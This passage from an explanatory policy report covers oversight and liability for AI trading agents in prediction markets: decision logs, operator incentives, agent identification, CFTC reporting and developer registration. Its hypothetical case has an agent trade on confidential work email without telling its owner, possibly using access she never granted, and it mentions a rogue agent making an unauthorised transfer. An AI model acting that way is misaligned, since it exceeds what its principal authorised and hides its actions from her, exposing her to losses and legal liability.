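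ESMA's supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading covers AI and its treatment under the EU's AI Act. Its most important point for human oversight may be that trading remains algorithmic even if people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. If an AI chooses the price and quantity, a firm can't avoid the rules by having an employee click "approve". The briefing is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, but it sets out what supervisors expect of firms.

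These rules apply to a prediction market only if its contracts count as financial instruments. A contract on interest rates is more likely to qualify than one on a football match, which a country may treat as gambling. An AI could therefore be subject to trading controls in one market but not in another on the same website.

US regulators have said less about AI specifically. In a May 2025 speech, *Keynote Remarks Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin Johnson*, Johnson (2025) listed "the absence of a human in the loop" among the risks of AI agents in financial markets. She was giving her own views, and the speech created no duties. She also didn't address what a human could do about a system that trades faster than a person can read.

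### What a decision log must record

Reviewing an AI's decisions afterwards requires evidence of what it knew and did at the time. A useful log would contain:

- the exact time, the contract and the version of its terms;
- the model, prompt and settings, and copies of the pages and data that the AI used;
- the AI's output, and every resulting order, trade or ruling;
- the limits in force and the result of each automatic check, including rejected orders;
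- each alert, who received it, when that person opened it and what they did;
- every override, shutdown, restart and change to a limit, with the name of the person responsible.

Knight's case shows why the log has to link each trade to the decision that caused it. Knight's staff could see the unwanted positions but not their source. Software that compared the orders entering the server with those leaving it could have shown that 212 customer orders were producing millions of outgoing orders.

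The log should keep the AI's stated reasons, which are unreliable evidence, separate from its inputs and actions. The AI should not be able to edit or delete entries.

Full records of 1,000 decisions a minute, at 50 kilobytes each, would take up 72 gigabytes a day. A market maker could instead save each order and setting change, and store full inputs only when its fair-price estimate changes or a control triggers. It should keep the records at least until the contract has settled and the deadline for complaints has passed.

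Regulators already collect some trading data. On 23 November 2026, the CFTC published a reporting rule for event contracts that buyers pay for in full. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* mentions guidance on information that identifies traders, but does not mention models, prompts or human approvals. These reports could help an investigator find a suspicious trade, but she would need the firm's own log to learn why its AI made the trade.

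A log is useful only if somebody learns from it. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later another one did.

### Overseeing the operator

An operator earns fees while trading continues, even on trades caused by a faulty AI. Suppose a market trades 10,000 contracts a minute at around $0.50. PredictionMarketBench simulates Kalshi's fee, which is 1.75 cents per contract at that price. The operator would earn $175 a minute, so it would lose $3,500 in fees during a 20-minute halt. If a fault made the price wrong by 10 cents, traders on one side would lose $1,000 a minute to those on the other, and the operator would lose nothing directly.

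Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, which both want stricter financial regulation, objected that the CFTC's principles leave too much to exchanges, whose interests differ from the public's. The CFTC replied that exchanges benefit from a reputation for sound markets and already have to minimise conflicts of interest. It said its examinations could check whether an exchange spends enough on compliance and whether other staff interfere in investigations. It also cited research suggesting that exchanges run for shareholders often have a stronger incentive to protect customers than those run for their members.

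Reputation is an incentive, though it works best when customers can see what went wrong. Traders will notice if a market breaks down for an hour, but they are less likely to notice that staff waited ten minutes after seeing a warning before halting trading. Examinations may reveal the delay, but only afterwards.

Published rules that halt a market automatically would remove some of the operator's discretion. A compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on trading volume could make the remaining decisions, with the power to halt a market without asking the business side. The log should include halts the officer considered and rejected, since an operator protecting its fees will mostly do so by leaving markets open.

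The operator could also refund all the fees it collected between a trigger and the halt. In this example, waiting ten minutes would then earn it nothing instead of $1,750. The refund wouldn't compensate traders who bought at a bad price, and it wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. An operator with its own market maker might want an early halt to protect the market maker's quotes, or a late one if the market maker is profiting from the fault. An outside reviewer would therefore need the market maker's trading records as well as the operator's log.

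## Identifying agents and assigning responsibility

Investigators can use a log to trace a bad order to an account and may still not know who is answerable for it. The CFTC put this problem on the agenda of a public forum scheduled for 28 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), one session was to discuss agents that transact for other people and which of the agency's requirements might apply to them. The agenda announced no decisions. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach that is mindful of the risks and asked the industry for its views. He has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

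Rules for AI agents in prediction markets would have to specify how a regulator can tell whose money an agent is trading, whether the agent's developer must register, and who is liable when the agent breaks the law.

### What "know your agent" would require

Financial firms already have "know your customer" duties, which means they must check who someone is before opening an account. "Know your agent" would extend this to software. Suppose Nadia has passed an exchange's identity check and wants an agent to trade $1,000 for her. The exchange could proceed as follows:

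1. Nadia registers the agent under her own account and names its developer, model and version.
2. The exchange gives the agent its own key, which the agent's software uses to sign each order.
3. Nadia attaches permissions to the key, such as a $300 limit on open positions and an expiry date of 30 June.
4. The exchange checks each order's signature and permissions, and records the agent's identifier with every trade.
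5. Nadia, her broker or the exchange can revoke the key, which cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones.

If Nadia gave the agent her password instead, the exchange couldn't reliably tell its trades from hers. It also couldn't block the agent without blocking her too.

The key proves which credential signed an order, but not what produced the order. Nadia could use the agent's key for a trade she chose herself, and a developer could switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone. The exchange would have to rely on declarations, with penalties for false ones, or require large firms to prove which software they were running. Knowing the model's name may not help much, because two agents can use the same version of a model with different prompts and trade in opposite directions.

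Agents can also hire other agents. If Nadia's agent passes $100 to a specialist in weather contracts, the specialist's permissions should be no wider than those of her agent, and revoking her agent's key should also revoke the specialist's. Otherwise the specialist could keep trading with her money after she has shut down her own agent.

### What US exchanges will have to collect

Regulators will learn much more about principals under the CFTC's data-reporting rule of 23 November 2026. Under the older rules, exchanges had to report data identifying a trader only if they already kept it, as Breen explains in *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. The CFTC said this had been enough when most trading went through brokers with their own reporting duties. But many retail traders now deal directly with the exchange.

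The new duties start in stages. The new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The earliest duties apply 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which implies publication on 30 November 2026. According to National Law Review, the duty to file traders' identities applies 12 months after publication, so it should begin around the end of November 2027.

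| From | What exchanges must do |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2027 | Publish the time, price and size of each trade, and report how each contract settled |
| 26 July 2027 | Meet the main requirements for reporting positions |
| About 30 November 2027 | File data identifying each trader |

*The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that exchanges must submit the identity files by 9 a.m. each day. The files contain each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. They also list anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it.

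Nothing on that list would reveal that an agent placed a trade. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, a law firm's summary of the earlier draft, lists the same kinds of information and mentions no field for software, a model or a developer. If Nadia's agent made 500 trades in a month and she made three, the identity file would record all 503 as hers.

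That is still useful, since the regulator's main concern is usually the person behind the account. The employer's name could reveal that someone betting on a company's product launch works there. The 10% rule could expose a backer who funds an agent through a friend's account. But if 20 people each put up 5% of the money for one agent, none reaches the threshold, and the file might name only the account holder.

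According to Gayed, an exchange must file a settlement report by noon on the next business day, giving each contract's outcome and the exact data source used to resolve it. An exchange that relied on an AI judge would at least have to name a source for the ruling, but the rule as Gayed describes it doesn't require naming the model.

### Wallets without names

Anyone can create a crypto wallet by having a program generate a random private key. No company has to approve the wallet or ask for a name, and an agent could make 1,000 wallets in seconds. On a blockchain, unlike on a licensed exchange, everyone can see what a wallet traded, but its owner may be unknown.

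Investigators can sometimes trace the money to a crypto exchange that has checked the owner's identity. This becomes harder if an agent keeps its winnings in crypto and uses them to pay for its own computing, because the money may never pass through a company that knows who the principal is.

A wallet can still enforce limits on an agent whose owner is anonymous. The controls in DX Terminal Pro, such as the owner's power to pause an agent, didn't require anyone to know the owner's name. But only the owner can revoke the agent's authority this way, and a regulator who discovers that the agent is manipulating a market doesn't know whom to contact.

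One compromise is a credential from a company that has checked the owner's identity. The wallet could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its owner passed the check without revealing the owner's name. The company would disclose the name only if a court ordered it to. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* mentions these proofs among the methods that crypto platforms are considering for agents.

However, people could rent out their credentials. If a market limited each person to $10,000, a manipulator could pay 20 strangers $50 each and build a $200,000 position for an extra $1,000. The credentials would identify 20 real people, none of whom had chosen the trades. Penalties for lending a credential would help, as they do for lending a bank account, but they would be hard to enforce abroad.

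### Whether developers must register

Under US law, whether a company must register depends on what it does for its customers. Mondaq's *Want to get into CFTC regulated event contract markets* explains that an introducing broker lets customers enter orders for event contracts but doesn't hold their money or execute their trades. A futures commission merchant can hold customers' money. A commodity trading advisor is paid to advise others on trading futures or swaps. An agent's developer might fall into one of these categories or none.

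The advisor category is the closest fit, but people who give everyone the same advice and don't direct clients' accounts are exempt. The CFTC adopted this exemption after a federal court ruled in *Taucher v. Born* (1999) that requiring certain publishers of newsletters and trading software to register violated their freedom of speech. Advisors are also exempt if they have no more than 15 clients in 12 months and don't present themselves to the public as advisors.

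A developer whose program shows every buyer the same forecast would probably be exempt. A developer whose service chooses and places trades in customers' accounts looks much more like an advisor directing those accounts. Software that a customer runs on her own computer is harder to classify. It tailors its decisions to her money and positions, as a personal advisor would, but the developer may never see those decisions or know that she is using it.

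Free software makes registration even harder. If a student publishes an agent's code and 5,000 strangers download it, she has no clients, earns nothing and can't switch the agents off. Requiring her to register would tell the regulator who she is but give it little control over the agents. Registering companies that run agents for paying customers would make more sense, because they can see the trades, change the software and revoke access.

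### Who is liable for one bad trade

Suppose Nadia manages product launches for a phone maker. Her trading agent also keeps her calendar, so she lets it read her work email. An exchange lists a contract that pays if the company puts its new phone on sale by 31 March, and a YES contract costs $0.30. A confidential email says the company will unveil the phone on 28 March. The agent mistakes the unveiling for the start of sales and buys 1,000 YES contracts for $300, without telling Nadia why. The company unveils the phone on time but doesn't sell it until April, so she loses the $300.

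The trade may have been illegal even though it lost money. US derivatives law allows some trading on private information. A grain company, for example, can hedge using what it knows about its own business. But an employee who trades on her employer's secrets for her own benefit, in breach of her duty to keep them confidential, can commit fraud under the CFTC's Rule 180.1 if she acts intentionally or recklessly.

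Nadia had the information and the duty, but the decision to trade was made by the agent, which has no legal duties and can't commit an offence. Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* says that US law must attribute everything an AI agent does to a person or company, even when the agent behaves unpredictably. That makes the trade Nadia's, but it doesn't establish that she had the state of mind Rule 180.1 requires.

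The Commodity Exchange Act treats the acts of "any official, agent, or other person" working for a principal, within the scope of the job, as the principal's own. Congress wrote this with people in mind. It is unsettled whether the provision covers software, and whether a court could treat a program's reasoning as its owner's intention.

#### The principal

Nadia's liability depends on what she told the agent to do and what she knew. If she asked it to look for profitable information in her work email, that request would be direct evidence of intent. If she gave it access to her email so that it could manage her calendar, knew it could trade on any market and ignored a warning about her employer's contracts, the CFTC might argue that she was reckless. If the agent had gained access to her email without her knowledge, the case against her would be weak. Criminal charges would be harder to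 prove than civil ones, because prosecutors must show that she acted wilfully.

The exchange may have an easier case. If its rulebook bans employees from trading contracts about their employer, the exchange could punish the breach without proving fraud, much as Kalshi fined three candidates for betting on their own campaigns. The outcome would depend largely on whether the rule covers trades that the account holder didn't know about.

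Each of these possibilities depends on evidence of what Nadia authorised. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Mondaq describes the same problem with AI shopping. A consumer asks an assistant for the best deal on running shoes, receives a pair she would never have chosen and disputes the charge. To be paid, the company has to show what the consumer authorised, so Mondaq advises firms to secure access to agents' logs and to records of their users' instructions. A record of a trading agent's permissions would be better evidence than a long chat. If Nadia had excluded contracts about her employer and the agent had bought them anyway, that record would count strongly in her favour.

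#### Everyone else

| Party | What could make it liable | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It broke a promise about the agent, built it carelessly or helped users trade illegally | Its terms may exclude losses, and aiding an offence requires wilful conduct |
| Model supplier | Its model had a defect that caused the trade | It didn't choose the email access, the markets or the limits |
| Broker | It failed to supervise its own staff and agents | Nadia may have brought her own software |
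| Exchange | It failed to monitor trading or enforce its rules | Private claims require proof of bad faith |

The developer's marketing could matter a great deal. If the developer advertised that the agent "finds an edge in your inbox", it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the trade. If it sold a general assistant and Nadia connected the trading account herself, her complaint against the developer would be weaker. A broker that supplied the agent would be more exposed to liability than one that only passed on the orders, because the software would be part of its own service.

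*2026 Membership Book* sets out the exchange's duty to monitor trading and enforce its contracts' terms. That duty doesn't make the exchange responsible for every illegal trade, but the new identity data may lead people to expect more of it. An exchange that has recorded Nadia's employer could block her account, and any agent attached to it, from trading contracts about that company. Once such a check is easy to run, an exchange will find it harder to explain why it doesn't have one.

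Policymakers disagree about who should bear the cost. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* describes a Senate hearing at which Ruben Gallego asked who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised bank transfer, and the nominee, Rebekah Jurata, declined to take a position. Some banks have put the liability on customers who let agents into their accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes exempting AI companies from liability and told Congress in September 2026 that they should be "liable for what they build and generate".

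Bessent's approach would give suppliers a reason to fix faults that affect millions of users. But a supplier can't see that Nadia works for the phone maker, and making it pay for her trade might lead it to ban trading altogether. The developer could easily exclude the user's employer by default, and Nadia could do the same in her settings. Liability would prevent more bad trades if it fell mainly on the people who can take such precautions.

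#### Returning the profit without proving intent

A law could separate repayment from punishment. If the phone had gone on sale in time, Nadia would have received $1,000 for her $300, gaining $700 at the expense of traders on the other side. The law could require her to return that $700 whether or not she knew about the trade, while fines and criminal charges would still require proof that she acted recklessly or intentionally.

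This rule would stop principals from keeping the gains when nobody can prove intent. An innocent principal would lose only a profit she wasn't entitled to. But the rule wouldn't deter much by itself. If investigators detected one illegal trade in ten and took back only the profit, a dishonest principal would keep the profit from the other nine. The rule would also need penalties for people who deliberately leave their agents unrestricted, which would again require proving what they knew.

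### Approaches elsewhere

India already has rules close to "know your agent". In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors. Exchanges must give algorithms identifiers that are attached to their orders. A customer's software can connect to a broker only with a key specific to that customer and the software's supplier, and the exchange must approve the supplier. A supplier that keeps its algorithm's logic secret must also register as a research analyst and register the algorithm again whenever the logic changes.

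The last requirement would be awkward for agents built on language models, because a developer who edits an agent's prompt every week might need 52 registrations a year. A workable version would have to distinguish a new strategy from a corrected typo, which is hard when small edits can have large effects.

In the EU, investment firms' transaction reports already have a field for the algorithm that made the investment decision, but it covers only the firm's own algorithms. If a customer's agent sends an order through an ordinary brokerage account, the report may show only the customer, as under the CFTC's rule.

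The Indian approach gives investigators more information about retail agents, and the European one places fewer demands on small developers. A prediction market would get much of the benefit of both if it required an identifier on each order but didn't require approval of the agent's strategy. The identifier would show which trades came from an agent and who could switch it off, and the developer could fix a fault without waiting for permission.

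### Privacy and small developers

The CFTC's identity requirement applies to small bets too. Someone who buys ten contracts at $0.62, a $6.20 bet, will have to give the exchange her employer's name. Trading records can also reveal political opinions or worries about an employer's finances. If thieves stole them along with names and home addresses, the harm to some traders could be much greater than the loss of everything they had bet. The draft rule would have made exchanges keep the identity data for at least five years after a contract ended.

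The same draft set the threshold for reporting large positions at 125,000 contracts or $125,000, to leave out the vast majority of retail traders. The CFTC could also have set a threshold for collecting identities, but it would have missed Nadia's $300 trade, and insiders could have stayed below it by splitting their bets. The agency's stated aims of detecting insider trading and wash trading support collecting data on small accounts.

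Exchanges may not need to send every trader's details to the regulator each day. They could hold the names themselves and report a code for each person, with the same code used on every exchange. The CFTC could then see that one trader held large positions on both Kalshi and Polymarket US, and ask for the name only if the pattern looked suspicious. Investigations would start more slowly, and somebody would have to issue the codes and protect the list that links them to people. Exchanges could also limit the employment data they collect. Before the CFTC proposed its rule, Kalshi had announced employment checks only for selected markets where inside information is especially valuable, according to Breen.

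Publishing agent identifiers would raise a different privacy problem, because rivals could follow a successful agent's trades to copy them or set traps for it. The exchange and the regulator need the identifiers, but the public doesn't and could instead receive totals, such as each model's share of a contract's open positions.

The burden on developers depends mainly on whether the law requires identification or a full licence. Suppose a licence costs $60,000 a year in lawyers, audits and staff. A company with 100,000 users would pay 60 cents per user, while one with 200 users would pay $300 per user and would probably close or move abroad. Meeting an identification requirement, by filling in a form and using separate keys, might take the small company a few days. The law could require a licence only from companies that hold more than, say, $1 million of customers' money. This limit would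 apply to the combined total for all companies under the same owner, so that nobody could avoid it by splitting a company up.

A threshold leaves customers of small developers with less protection. A company that runs agents for 200 people with $1,000 each controls $200,000, and a serious fault could lose most of it. Firm caps on exposure and bans on withdrawals would reduce that risk more directly than a licence would, because they work even if the developer is careless or can't pay compensation.
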